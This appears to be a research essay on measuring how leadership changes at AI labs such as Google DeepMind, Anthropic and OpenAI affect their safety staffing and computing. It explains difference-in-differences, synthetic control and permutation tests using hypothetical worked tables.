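Google says Hassabis wanted the change. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis focus on shaping the future of AGI, and Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand". In *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*, a Chinese-language article drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, 赵 adds that the decision was not hasty. In July, Hassabis had proposed an American body to regulate AI, modeled on the financial industry's self-regulator.

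Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June but still had not released it by August. Calcalist reported that the model trailed rivals in internal tests in areas such as coding. *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) reported that Brin had told hundreds of employees in April to move faster. In one week in June, Google lost a co-leader of Gemini to OpenAI and a Nobel laureate to Anthropic. Google did not attribute the change of leader to the delays, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

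Both accounts can be true. Hassabis may have wanted to leave operations for years and found Pichai readier to agree when Gemini was late. One of Nolan's engineers similarly suggested that the model's problems might have contributed to "speeding up some of these power shifts". In that case, Hassabis's own wishes made the change possible, and business conditions determined its date and perhaps the kind of successor. Kavukcuoglu had been closely involved in recent model releases, experience that a board worried about late models would look for.

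Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist, announced the same day that he was leaving to start a company. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (Axios, 2026) reports that Google will invest in it. Google said the two moves were unconnected, and Pichai wrote that Dean wanted to try something new. Alex Turner, who had resigned from DeepMind's safety team in June, wrote in an update to his essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Dean had left to honor a pledge. The essay is about Google's April 2026 deal with the Pentagon, which let the military use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. If Turner is right, Dean's exit had little to do with late models. Even then, it would be a poor test of how leaders affect safety budgets, because Dean had reportedly stopped managing large teams in 2023.

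### Safety work after the handover

Turner resigned two months before the handover, so the resignation can't count against Kavukcuoglu, but a reorganization that Google planned for early September might. It would move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to the global affairs division, which also handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports worries inside the company that the team would become less independent and less able to find risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Staff also feared losing access, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

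Critics at OpenAI objected that the company had moved its safety staff closer to the people building models, while critics at Google objected that it was moving some of its safety staff further away. These objections are consistent because safety staff need both access to a model and freedom to criticize it, and either move can deprive them of one of the two. A researcher therefore can't assume that merging safety staff with research always helps safety or that separating them always harms it.

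Google had made the opposite move in 2024, when it transferred its Responsible AI teams into DeepMind. Pichai was chief executive both times. He approved the 2024 transfer and presumably had to approve the 2026 one too, because it moved teams between DeepMind and a division that Kavukcuoglu does not run. It is therefore hard to blame the new head of the lab for a transfer that his boss probably decided.

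The transfer also makes any simple count unreliable, as the merger with Google Brain did in 2023, because it lowers the lab's safety share without changing Google's total. The team seems to be separate from the one that studies catastrophic risk, so its transfer is weak evidence about that work.

Hassabis's beliefs are easier to score for this handover than they were for DeepMind's merger with Google Brain in 2023. He signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction a month after the merger and three years before the handover. Scoring the handover also requires a comparable statement from Kavukcuoglu, which is missing.

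### Anthropic: a delay under the same leader

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26. Five weeks later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller experiments would continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

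A company about to sell shares would normally want to show investors its next product quickly, so the delay is evidence against the idea that a listing always weakens safety. Anthropic's investors also had less power than most. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) reports that, under the structure in the company's filing, most of the board is elected by a trust whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, and the seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. New shareholders who disliked the delay could sell their shares but could not vote Amodei out.

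Anthropic also had commercial reasons to wait. It was well ahead of Google that summer, and a lab in front risks less by pausing than one that is catching up. Better security protects models that competitors would like to steal, and a reputation for caution helps a company that sells to banks and governments. A less worried leader might have made some of the same choices for these reasons, though that doesn't make Amodei insincere.

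The delay and Meta's cuts in 2022 and 2023 show that a lab can increase or reduce its safety efforts without changing its leader.

It does not prove that leaders' beliefs are unimportant. Amodei decided on the delay, and someone with different beliefs might have refused. Comparing Anthropic in October and November can't show what such a person would have done, because Amodei was in charge in both months. He might also have acted on a belief he had held for years. A leader who has always thought that labs should slow down once models reach some level of ability won't slow down until they reach it. The policy would then change suddenly without any change in belief. OpenAI's slowdown in August may have been an example, since the company had defined its critical threshold in advance.

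### When the leader stays but the beliefs change

Beliefs can also change during a leader's time in office. In 2018, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025, and Pichai was chief executive on both dates. The pledge was a policy rather than a private opinion, and it concerned weapons and surveillance rather than loss of control, but a 2018 record of Google's position would have been out of date from February 2025.

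This matters for the equation in the first section. Suppose a leader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent when taking the job and 25 percent two years later, and the lab's safety share rises from 4 to 6 percent. A study that assigns each leader one fixed belief would record no change in belief, so it would have to attribute the whole 2-point rise to business or luck. If it also recorded the later estimate, it could count the rise as evidence that beliefs affect the safety share.

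The remedy is to record leaders' statements on a regular schedule, perhaps every quarter, instead of collecting quotations after something happens. Amodei's essay explains a decision he had already made, so it has the same weakness as remarks a new leader makes after cutting a team. Statements from the summer of 2026 would be better evidence. Old beliefs could explain the delay if Amodei had already described the conditions under which Anthropic should pause. If he had argued against pausing, either his beliefs or his business had changed.

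### What the delay does to the numbers

A lab can delay a training run without giving safety research more resources, and the usual measures can fail to show the difference. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing. Customers use 34, the next big training run needs 40, other capabilities research uses 22, and safety research uses 4. Safety gets about 6 percent of research computing, the share that Anthropic published for one week in July. If the lab delays the big run and uses the 40 units for something else, the results are as follows.

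| Use of the 40 units | Safety share of research computing | Safety share of all computing |
|---|---|---|
| The big training run, as planned | 6% | 4% |
| Smaller capabilities experiments | 6% | 4% |
| Customers | 15% | 4% |
| Safety research | 67% | 44% |

If the chips go to customers, the safety share of research computing more than doubles, even though safety researchers gain no chips. The share would drop back in January, when the training run starts. A new research head who arrived that month would appear to have cut safety work by more than half.

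The length of the delay also doesn't indicate how much it improves safety. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length. The benefit would depend mostly on what the staff did with the time, which the forecast doesn't measure.

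Anthropic is better placed than the other three labs to answer the last of the five questions, because it has already published a baseline for computing. It could repeat the July measurement in December, while the big run is on hold, and again in February, using the same categories and averaging over several weeks. It would also need to report how many chips safety researchers used, because nobody could tell a real increase from the case in the third row of the table using percentages alone.

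## Comparing labs over time

Repeating Anthropic's computing measurement would show how safety work changed at one lab, but not whether the same thing happened at other labs. When every lab is short of chips, safety teams may shrink under new and old leaders alike. Using a method called *difference-in-differences*, researchers can estimate this shared decline from labs that kept their leaders, then subtract it from the change at the lab with a new leader. In *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025) trace the method to the 1840s and call it the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences.

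### The basic calculation

The method needs only four numbers.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A, which gets a new leader | 5% | 3% | −2 points |
| Comparison labs, which keep theirs | 5% | 4% | −1 point |
| Difference | | | −1 point |

The comparison labs stand in for lab A under its old leader. They fell by 1 point, so lab A would have dropped from 5 percent to 4 percent anyway. It dropped to 3 percent, and the extra 1-point drop is the estimated effect of the new leader.

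The labs don't have to start at the same level. If the comparison labs had gone from 9 percent to 8, the answer would still be −1, because the subtraction removes any lasting gap between labs, such as one due to a lab's stronger tradition of safety research.

The main assumption, *parallel trends*, is that without the new leader, lab A's share would have changed by as many points as the comparison labs' share did. Nobody can check this directly because lab A did not keep its old leader. The method also assumes that lab A did not react to the change in advance. Twitter's hiring freeze before Elon Musk's takeover would violate this assumption.

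Even with good data, the answer depends on how the researcher averages. Baker and colleagues demonstrate this with American counties in states that did or did not expand public health insurance in 2014. Between 2013 and 2014, deaths per 100,000 adults rose by 9.3 in the average county with the expansion and by 9.1 in the average county without it, so the expansion seemed to make almost no difference. When they weighted counties by population, so that the result described the average adult rather than the average county, the estimate became a reduction of 2.6 deaths per 100,000.

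Researchers comparing labs also have to choose between a simple average and one weighted by staff. If a comparison lab with 4,000 staff falls by 1.5 points and one with 1,000 staff falls by half a point, the simple average is −1 and the weighted average is −1.3. Lab A's new leader then accounts for 1 point of Lab A's fall using the simple average, or 0.7 using the weighted one. The simple average seems better here because each lab makes one set of decisions about safety, however many people it employs.

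The choice between points and percentages can matter even more. If lab A falls from 10 percent to 6 percent while the comparison labs fall from 5 percent to 3 percent, lab A has fallen by 4 points and the others by 2, so the estimate is −2 points. In proportional terms, they all fell by 40 percent, so the estimate is zero. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) warns that trends that are parallel on one scale usually aren't parallel on another. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results, and have a reason for their choice. For example, the proportional scale is right if a squeeze makes every lab cut its safety staff by the same fraction.

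### When the board reacts to a bad year

Difference-in-differences lacks the random assignment that makes the two groups comparable in a randomized trial. Boards choose when to replace leaders, and *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) shows which ways of choosing are compatible with parallel trends.

Directors may want a more commercial leader because their lab has always spent heavily on safety. This causes little bias, because subtracting the lab's earlier safety share from its later one removes any constant difference between labs. The bias is larger when directors react to a temporary peak. Suppose a lab normally has 4 percent of its staff in safety, but a one-year project raises this to 5 percent. The directors object to the cost and replace the leader, and then the project ends on schedule. The share returns to 4 percent whoever is in charge. If the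 comparison labs' shares don't change, the estimated effect of the new leader is −1 percentage point, although the new leader did nothing.

A longer run of data would show the peak. With only one year of data from before the leadership change, a researcher could not tell that 5 percent was unusual.

### Labs with unequal exposure

A commercial shock can break parallel trends by hitting one lab harder than the others. In the basic example, the comparison labs lost 1 point. If a slump caused that entire loss and hit lab A twice as hard, the slump alone would account for the 2 points lab A lost. The estimated effect of the new leader is then zero instead of −1.

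| How hard the slump hit lab A, compared with the other labs | Loss predicted from business alone | Left over for the new leader |
|---|---|---|
| Equally hard | −1 | −1 |
| One and a half times as hard | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Twice as hard | −2 | 0 |
| Three times as hard | −3 | +1 |

In the last row, the four numbers are the same, but the new leader protected the safety team. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) mentions that some textbooks list "common shocks" as a separate assumption from parallel trends. The distinction is useful for comparing AI labs, whose trends might have matched closely for years until an event threatened only some of them.

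The advertising slump of 2022 hurt Meta and Google but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which had no advertising business. ChatGPT's launch threatened Google's search engine much more than Meta's social networks. A drop in investors' enthusiasm would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more, because they have relied on raising money from outside, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division can draw on a parent company's profits.

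To correct for this, a researcher needs a number for each lab's exposure. For advertising, that could be the share of the lab's (or its parent's) revenue that came from ads in the last full year before the slump, multiplied by the fall in advertising spending across the industry. The following example applies this to three labs, assuming spending fell by 10 percent.

| Lab | Revenue from ads | Predicted loss of revenue | Change in safety share |
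|---|---|---|---|
| A, new leader | 90% | 9% | −2 points |
| B, same leader | 45% | 4.5% | −1 point |
| C, same leader | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Labs B and C kept their leaders, so comparing them shows that the slump reduced safety share by 1 point for every 4.5 percent of revenue lost. At that rate, lab A's revenue loss predicts its entire 2-point fall. A researcher who ignored differences in exposure to the slump and compared lab A with the average of B and C would have attributed 1.5 points of the fall to the new leader.

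Each lab's exposure has to be measured before the shock, because revenue losses afterwards depend partly on what the new leader did, as Twitter's loss of advertisers showed. Two labs aren't enough to test whether the effect is proportional to exposure, because a straight line can always pass through two points. A third lab with an unchanged leader and, say, 20 percent of its revenue from ads would allow that test.

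Dependence on outside capital is harder to measure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing for its stock market listing, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, and that it had committed to about $800 billion of computing. Anthropic didn't need investors if judged by that half-year's cash flow, but its cash would cover about 16 percent of its computing commitments.

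Revenue, which reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, will pay for some of the computing, but leaders who sign contracts for years ahead surely care about more than the current half-year. A reasonable compromise between the two extremes might be to count the payments due over the next two years, minus cash and the revenue the lab expected before the shock. A researcher would need that revenue forecast from every lab, including those that have never filed to go public.

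Even if nobody can agree on a number for each lab's exposure, they may still be able to rank the labs by exposure. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, describe a method called bracketing, which uses one comparison group that is more exposed than the treated group and another that is less exposed. Suppose safety work falls by 2 points at lab A, by 3 at a more exposed lab and by half a point at a less exposed lab. The new leader's effect then lies between −1.5 and +1, so it could be negative or positive. If safety work at lab A had fallen by 4 points, the range would be −3.5 to −1, and the new leader would have reduced safety work whatever the exact exposure.

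Google in early 2023 could be compared with Meta, which was more exposed to the advertising slump because it gets a larger share of its revenue from advertising, and with Microsoft, which was less exposed because it gets only a small share that way. This comparison works for the slump but not for ChatGPT's launch, which helped Microsoft because it was OpenAI's main backer.

### When safety staff move between labs

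Difference-in-differences also assumes that events at lab A don't affect the comparison labs. This is probably the least realistic of its assumptions, because researchers at AI labs change employers so often.

Suppose two labs each have 1,000 staff, 50 of them in safety. Lab A gets a new leader, and 20 of its safety researchers move to lab B.

| | Before | After | Safety share before | Safety share after | Change |
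|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 50 of 1,000 | 30 of 980 | 5.0% | 3.1% | −1.9 points |
| Lab B | 50 of 1,000 | 70 of 1,020 | 5.0% | 6.9% | +1.9 points |

The estimate is −3.8 points, about twice lab A's fall, because the calculation counts the same 20 people both when they leave one lab and when they join the other. The two labs together still employ 100 safety researchers.

*Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) shows that when a treatment spills over, difference-in-differences estimates the effect on the treated group minus the effect on the comparison group. Here that is −1.9 minus +1.9. Separating the two effects requires further assumptions. According to *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026), existing approaches require researchers to specify how the spillover travels from one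 unit to another.

Correcting for the spillover is unusually easy for AI labs, though it is guesswork for most subjects, because the spillover consists of identifiable people with public job histories. A researcher can take the 20 arrivals out of lab B's figures, which returns the lab's share to 5 percent and the estimate to −1.9.

Another remedy is to find a comparison lab that hired nobody from lab A. Economists who study regional policies similarly compare a region with others too far away to be affected. In AI, the labs that share OpenAI's market are also the ones that hire its staff. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France probably exchange few safety researchers with OpenAI, but they face different investors, customers and laws.

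Staff moves between labs can be very lopsided. Nolan cites SignalFire's finding that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio at Google DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. These figures cover engineers in general, but safety staff have made the same move, including Jan Leike in 2024. In July 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported that another senior safety and policy executive was leaving OpenAI, after several former colleagues had gone to Anthropic. Some have moved in the other direction, including Dylan Scandinaro in February 2026.

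Some staff moves do not cause double counting. By early 2025 Mira Murati had hired 20 people from OpenAI for her startup, but a comparison that left the startup out would count the move only once, as a loss for OpenAI. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains the decision. A hire like that raises Anthropic's safety staff without lowering any other lab's, but it would still distort an estimate for OpenAI that used Anthropic as the comparison.

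The reason for each move also matters. If lab A's researchers left because they distrusted its new leader, their departure is an effect of the leadership change, even if the leader wanted them to stay. If they left because lab B offered them twice the pay, the cause was commercial.

Spillovers can also make an effect look smaller than it is. If a new leader at lab A cuts safety testing to release models faster, lab B may feel it has to cut too. If lab A falls by 2 points and lab B falls by 1 in response, the estimate is −1, half the true effect on lab A. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) describes the same kind of underestimate when a policy helps nearby areas as well as its target.

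Anthropic's policies may well depend on its rivals in this way. Mowshowitz read the filing as committing the company to accept outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but to slow its research further only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later the company delayed a training run alone, so the condition can't have been absolute. If a lab bases its caution on what its competitors do, its behavior is a poor guide to what would have happened at a competitor whose leader had stayed.

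### Which labs can serve as comparisons?

Labs with unchanged leaders show the general trend, how a shock affects labs with different exposure to it, and roughly how much safety shares vary in ordinary quarters. California's SB 53, for example, applied to all the large American labs at once, so a rise in safety work at those that kept their leaders would help to show how much of Meta's increase came from the law and how much from Alexandr Wang's leadership.

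Few labs kept all their leaders, and Anthropic is the best candidate for a comparison. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still lists Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president, the jobs they took when they co-founded the company in 2021. Meta and Google kept their chief executives but changed the heads of their AI labs, so whether they count as comparisons depends on which post is being studied and who set the safety budget.

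Labs that changed leaders in the past are risky comparisons too, because they may still be adjusting. Roth and colleagues call a comparison between two already-treated groups "forbidden". For example, a researcher might judge Koray Kavukcuoglu's first year at Google DeepMind by comparing it with Meta. If Wang's policies are still raising Meta's safety share by 1 point a year, and DeepMind's share stays flat, the estimate for Kavukcuoglu is −1 point, which wrongly suggests that he cut safety. It is safer to compare each lab only with labs that have not yet changed leaders, and then combine the results.

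### Building a comparison lab from several others

No single lab resembles OpenAI very closely, but a mixture of labs might. The *synthetic control* method replaces the simple average of comparison labs with the weighted average that most closely follows lab A before the leadership change. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one.

*Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021), by one of the method's inventors, explains that synthetic control suits rare events affecting a few large units, such as California's 1988 tobacco control program. In older studies of such events, researchers chose their comparisons informally. One economist, for instance, estimated how the arrival of Cuban refugees in 1980 affected unemployment in Miami by comparing the city with four others. Synthetic control uses a formula to weight the comparison units, which makes it harder for researchers to pick the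 comparison that gives the answer they want.

In the example below, lab A changes leaders after the third quarter.

| Safety share | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| Lab B | 6.0% | 5.6% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Lab C | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| One quarter lab B, three quarters lab C | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 3.95% |

The mixture matches lab A exactly for three quarters, then ends at 3.95 percent. Lab A ends at 3.2 percent, so the estimated effect of the new leader is −0.75 percentage points.

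If the researcher adds a lab D, whose share was also 4.5, 4.4 and 4.3 percent but then fell to 3.3, a "mixture" made entirely of lab D fits the past just as well and gives an estimate of −0.1. The researcher cannot tell from the first three quarters which estimate to believe. *Synthetic Control with Weight Uncertainty* (2025) calls this weight instability and says it arises when the comparison units are highly correlated, as AI labs in the same market may well be. The relationship between the labs can also change after the event. If lab B starts preparing for a stock market listing in quarter 4, weights that worked in quarter 3 may stop working.

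Some labs are too unusual for any combination of other labs to match. According to a guide by the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, the treated unit's characteristics have to fall within the range that combinations of the other units can produce. An average of labs with safety shares between 2 and 6 percent can't reach 10 percent, so the lab with the highest share has no synthetic control. xAI, at the low end with two or three safety staff, has none either.

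Staff moves can distort the estimate more here than in the simpler method, because the weights may concentrate on a lab that the departing staff join, as *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) points out. In the earlier example of 20 moving researchers, lab B gains 1.9 points. If it is one of five equally weighted comparison labs and the other four stay flat, that gain raises the five labs' average by about 0.4, and the estimate is −2.3 instead of the correct −1.9. If lab B has 80 percent of the weight, the estimate is −3.4. Anthropic might easily get most of the weight in a synthetic OpenAI, and many of OpenAI's people go there.

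### Checking earlier trends

Researchers usually defend the parallel trends assumption by showing that the groups moved together before the event. This is worth doing, but *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) notes that earlier parallel trends are neither necessary nor sufficient for the assumption to hold. Roth and colleagues repeat an example in which boys and girls grow at about the same rate until age 13, when their heights diverge. It would be wrong to conclude that bar mitzvahs, which happen at that age, make boys taller.

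Two AI labs might grow at similar rates while both are doing research, and then one launches a popular product and appoints a product-minded leader in the same year. Their earlier trends would be parallel because the difference in their businesses had not yet affected their growth.

Tests for earlier trends also often miss them. Lab A might be drifting steadily away from the comparison labs while its new leader has no effect. If the data are equally noisy before and after the change, and a test has a 50 percent chance of detecting the drift beforehand, there is also a 50 percent chance that the drift will show up afterwards as a "significant" effect of the leader. Researchers normally aim to keep the rate of such false positives to 5 percent. With six labs and noisy headcounts, a test might find no earlier trend only because there was too little data to detect one.

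Some labs have too little data to test whether trends were parallel. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020), a guide to common errors in studies of pandemic policies, points out that a single observation before and after an event isn't enough for this test, and Parmy Olson's count from March 2026 is only one observation. The guide adds that trends close to a floor may be uninformative. A lab with two safety researchers can hardly cut any more, so a flat trend there is little evidence of how a larger team would have fared.

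A better use of earlier data is to ask how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Roth and colleagues describe a method by Rambachan and Roth that does this. Suppose the gap between lab A and the comparison labs never moved by more than 0.4 points in a quarter before the leadership change, then fell by 1 point in the quarter after it. Leaving measurement error aside, if the underlying drift after the change was no larger than its previous maximum, the leader's effect was between −0.6 and −1.4. The drift would have to be two and a half times that maximum to explain the whole fall. A reader might find that more plausible if ChatGPT came out that quarter than if nothing much happened.

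### OpenAI and Anthropic as a pair

It is tempting to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded after leaving in 2020 and 2021. They included Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and Daniela Amodei, who had been its vice president of safety and policy, according to Contrary Research. Nolan reports that the founders were concerned about OpenAI rapidly scaling up its technology without enough safeguards.

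The two labs therefore began with people who had worked on the same models, and they have since competed for the same chips, researchers and business customers. Both also prepared to go public in 2026. If they differed only in how worried their leaders were, the gap between their safety shares would measure the effect of that worry.

Difference-in-differences can't be applied to Anthropic's founding itself, though, because the company didn't exist beforehand. A researcher could try using the original OpenAI as a shared starting point, but the split changed both labs at once. The following example uses a made-up lab that splits in a similar way.

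| | Safety staff | All staff | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original lab | 30 | 200 | 15% |
| The old lab after the split | 10 | 170 | 6% |
| The new lab | 20 | 30 | 67% |

The gap between the two labs is 61 points, yet nobody has hired, fired or reassigned any safety researchers. People have just sorted themselves by what they already wanted to work on. The gap reflects beliefs, including the founders', but it doesn't show how a leader's beliefs affect a given group of staff.

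Researchers continued to sort themselves between the two labs after Anthropic was founded. Those who cared about safety had a reason to choose Anthropic, which made safety work easier to staff there than at OpenAI, whatever either chief executive decided. They had other reasons too, since Anthropic employees told SignalFire that they valued the autonomy and flexible working there.

Investors also chose which lab to back. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic* names Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two technology founders who also give money to reduce risks from AI, among the company's early backers. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance shareholders' returns with the interests of people its conduct affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status could lead some investors to value the shares less.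 Those who buy anyway are presumably more willing to accept spending on safety, so Anthropic's leaders may feel less pressure to cut it than OpenAI's leaders would in the same market.

Customers probably also chose labs that suited their preferences. A bank that worries about unpredictable software might choose Anthropic for its reputation for caution, then pay for more safety work. In that case, safety work would bring in revenue at Anthropic that it would not bring in at OpenAI, and a leader who cared only about profit would do more of it at Anthropic.

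Adjusting for these differences by comparing the labs only where their staff, investors and customers are alike would repeat the mistake of subtracting Twitter's lost advertising revenue, because the founders' beliefs helped to attract those people. Leaving the differences in gives the effect of founding a whole lab around worried leaders, which is useful to someone deciding whether to start or fund such a lab. It's a poor guide to what would happen if OpenAI's board appointed a more worried chief executive next year, because most of the staff, shareholders and customers would at first stay the same.

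Anthropic is more useful as a comparison for later events at OpenAI, such as the crisis of November 2023, because both labs can be observed before those events. The researcher would still have to exclude people who moved between the labs, allow for OpenAI's larger consumer business, and check that the two labs had been following parallel trends. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which has the only long series on both labs, suggests that they had not. In its data, the safety share of publications rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic, although missing posts may account for some of the difference.

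### The data that a comparison needs

The records described earlier for a single lab would supply most of the information needed to compare labs, if every lab kept them under the same definitions. A comparison also requires information about how the labs are linked and how they differ.

| What to record at every lab | Why |
|---|---|
| The previous and next employer of everyone who joins or leaves a safety team | To avoid counting the same person twice |
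| Sources of revenue, cash, and payments due over two years | To measure exposure before a shock arrives |
| The date on which each senior post changed hands, and who approved the safety budget | To find labs whose leaders really stayed the same |
| What each leader has said about catastrophic risk, each quarter | To see whether the new leader's beliefs differ from the old one's |

The total staff figure should include a separate count of people working on the lab's most advanced models. One commenter on the publications study argued that the important figure is the fraction of that work that is about safety, and that nobody can determine it from public sources.

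A sensible minimum would be two years of data before a leadership change and one year after. For six labs, that gives 72 quarterly observations, enough to spot a temporary peak and to test a synthetic control on quarters not used to choose its weights. Labs are unlikely to publish their cash forecasts or the names of their safety staff, so an outside auditor would have to hold the details and release only the shares, the net flows between labs and a few grades of exposure.

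Job moves are the easiest place to begin, because anyone could reconstruct the moves between OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic back to 2021 without any lab's cooperation.

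## Testing a difference against chance when there are few labs

A lab's safety share also moves for small reasons unrelated to leaders or markets, such as two researchers going on leave in the same quarter. A lab with a new leader might fall behind its comparison labs by chance alone. Researchers usually check for this with a significance test, which produces a *p-value*. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) defines this, in plain terms, as the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a stated model were true. Here the model is that the new leader made no difference. By convention, a result with a p-value of 0.05 or less is called "significant".

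A p-value of 0.05 does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the leader made a difference. Suppose that only 10 of every 100 new leaders change their labs' safety work, and that a test with a 0.05 threshold detects all 10. The test would also give significant results for about 4.5 of the other 90 by chance, so nearly a third of its significant results would be wrong.

### Why the standard tests fail

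Testing whether a gap is unusually large requires an estimate of how much the figures vary by chance. If only one lab has a new leader, that variability can't be estimated from its single figure, and a common formula treats it as zero. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated this situation with one treated unit, 100 comparison units and a treatment that had no effect. The test should have wrongly reported an effect 5 percent of the time, but it did so 84 percent of the time. With five treated units, the rate was still 15 percent.

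The other problem is that each year's figures resemble those of the year before. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2002) tested whether imaginary laws had changed women's wages. For each law, they picked 25 American states and a starting year at random. Up to 45 percent of the laws appeared to have a statistically significant effect. Wages in a state change slowly, so 21 years of data contain much less information than 21 independent observations would.

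For a long series, in a simple case, the paper shows how far a standard test goes wrong:

estimated variance ÷ true variance = (1 − ρλ) ÷ (1 + ρλ)

Here ρ measures how closely the unexplained part of the outcome follows its previous value, and λ measures the same for the treatment. Leaders rarely change from one quarter to the next, so λ is high for labs. Safety teams also keep most of their members from quarter to quarter, so ρ is probably high too. If both are 0.8, the estimated variance is 22 percent of the true one, and the false alarm rate rises from 5 percent to about 36 percent. Monthly figures help to date a change, but twelve of them provide far less evidence than twelve independent observations would.

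One remedy is to average each lab's figures into a single "before" and a single "after". Bertrand and colleagues (2004) found that this works well even with few states, provided that the test allows for the smaller sample. But averaging does not increase the number of labs with new leaders.

### The simplest permutation test

In a *permutation test*, the researcher treats each lab in turn as the one that changed leaders, recalculates the difference, and sees how the real result ranks among the others. This avoids having to estimate the effect of chance with a formula. In this example, lab A is the one that changed leaders.

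| Lab | Change in safety share (points) | Difference from the average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| A, new leader | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| B | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| C | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| D | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| E | 0 | +0.8 |
| F | −0.8 | −0.1 |

Lab A has the largest difference in either direction. If its new leader had no effect, and every lab was equally likely to be the one that changed leaders, this would happen one time in six, so the p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. With only six labs, the test can't produce a smaller p-value, however large lab A's difference is.

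The floor depends on how many ways there are to choose the labs with new leaders.

| Labs with new leaders | Possible choices | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 2 of 6 | 15 | 0.07 |
| 3 of 6 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 1 of 20 | 20 | 0.05 |

When three of six labs have new leaders, the test can reach a p-value of 0.05 only if those three labs had the three largest falls and the researcher predicted a fall in advance. A researcher who would also have counted a rise as evidence has to count the case where the other three labs are labeled as having new leaders, which doubles the smallest possible p-value to 0.10.

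These calculations assume that every lab was equally likely to change leaders. Roth and colleagues point out that permutation tests need stronger assumptions than other methods about how units come to be treated. If business trouble had made lab A twice as likely as each of the others to replace its leader, the p-value would be 2/7, or 0.29.

Small labs also distort the comparison. Alvarez and colleagues describe how tests that compare a small American state with larger ones produce too many false positives, because a small state's averages vary more. xAI's safety team is so small that a single resignation could put the lab last among six in percentage terms, whoever was in charge.

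A researcher can get a p-value below the floor set by the number of labs by comparing a lab with its own past. If the lab's first quarter under a new leader departs from the expected figure by more than any of the 19 quarters before it, the p-value is 1/20. But this requires nearly five years of earlier data in which the ordinary ups and downs stayed about the same size. Few AI labs have been stable for five years, and Anthropic is only about that old.

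### Reshuffling leaders within each lab

Comparing averages can also miss leaders who matter in opposite ways. If one new leader raises the safety share by 2 points and another cuts it by 2, the average effect is zero. Berry and Fowler developed a test that detects differences between leaders in any direction. Applied to labs, it works like this:

1. Subtract the all-lab average for each year from every lab's safety share, to remove trends across the industry. (This step is optional.)
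2. Calculate the average share under each leader, and record how much of the total variance these averages explain, a fraction called r².
3. Shuffle the order of the leaders within each lab. Keep each leader's years together, and leave the safety figures where they are.
4. Calculate the averages again under the shuffled leaders, and record the new r².
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles that explain more of the variance than the real order. When only a few orders are possible, the real order and any ties should count too.

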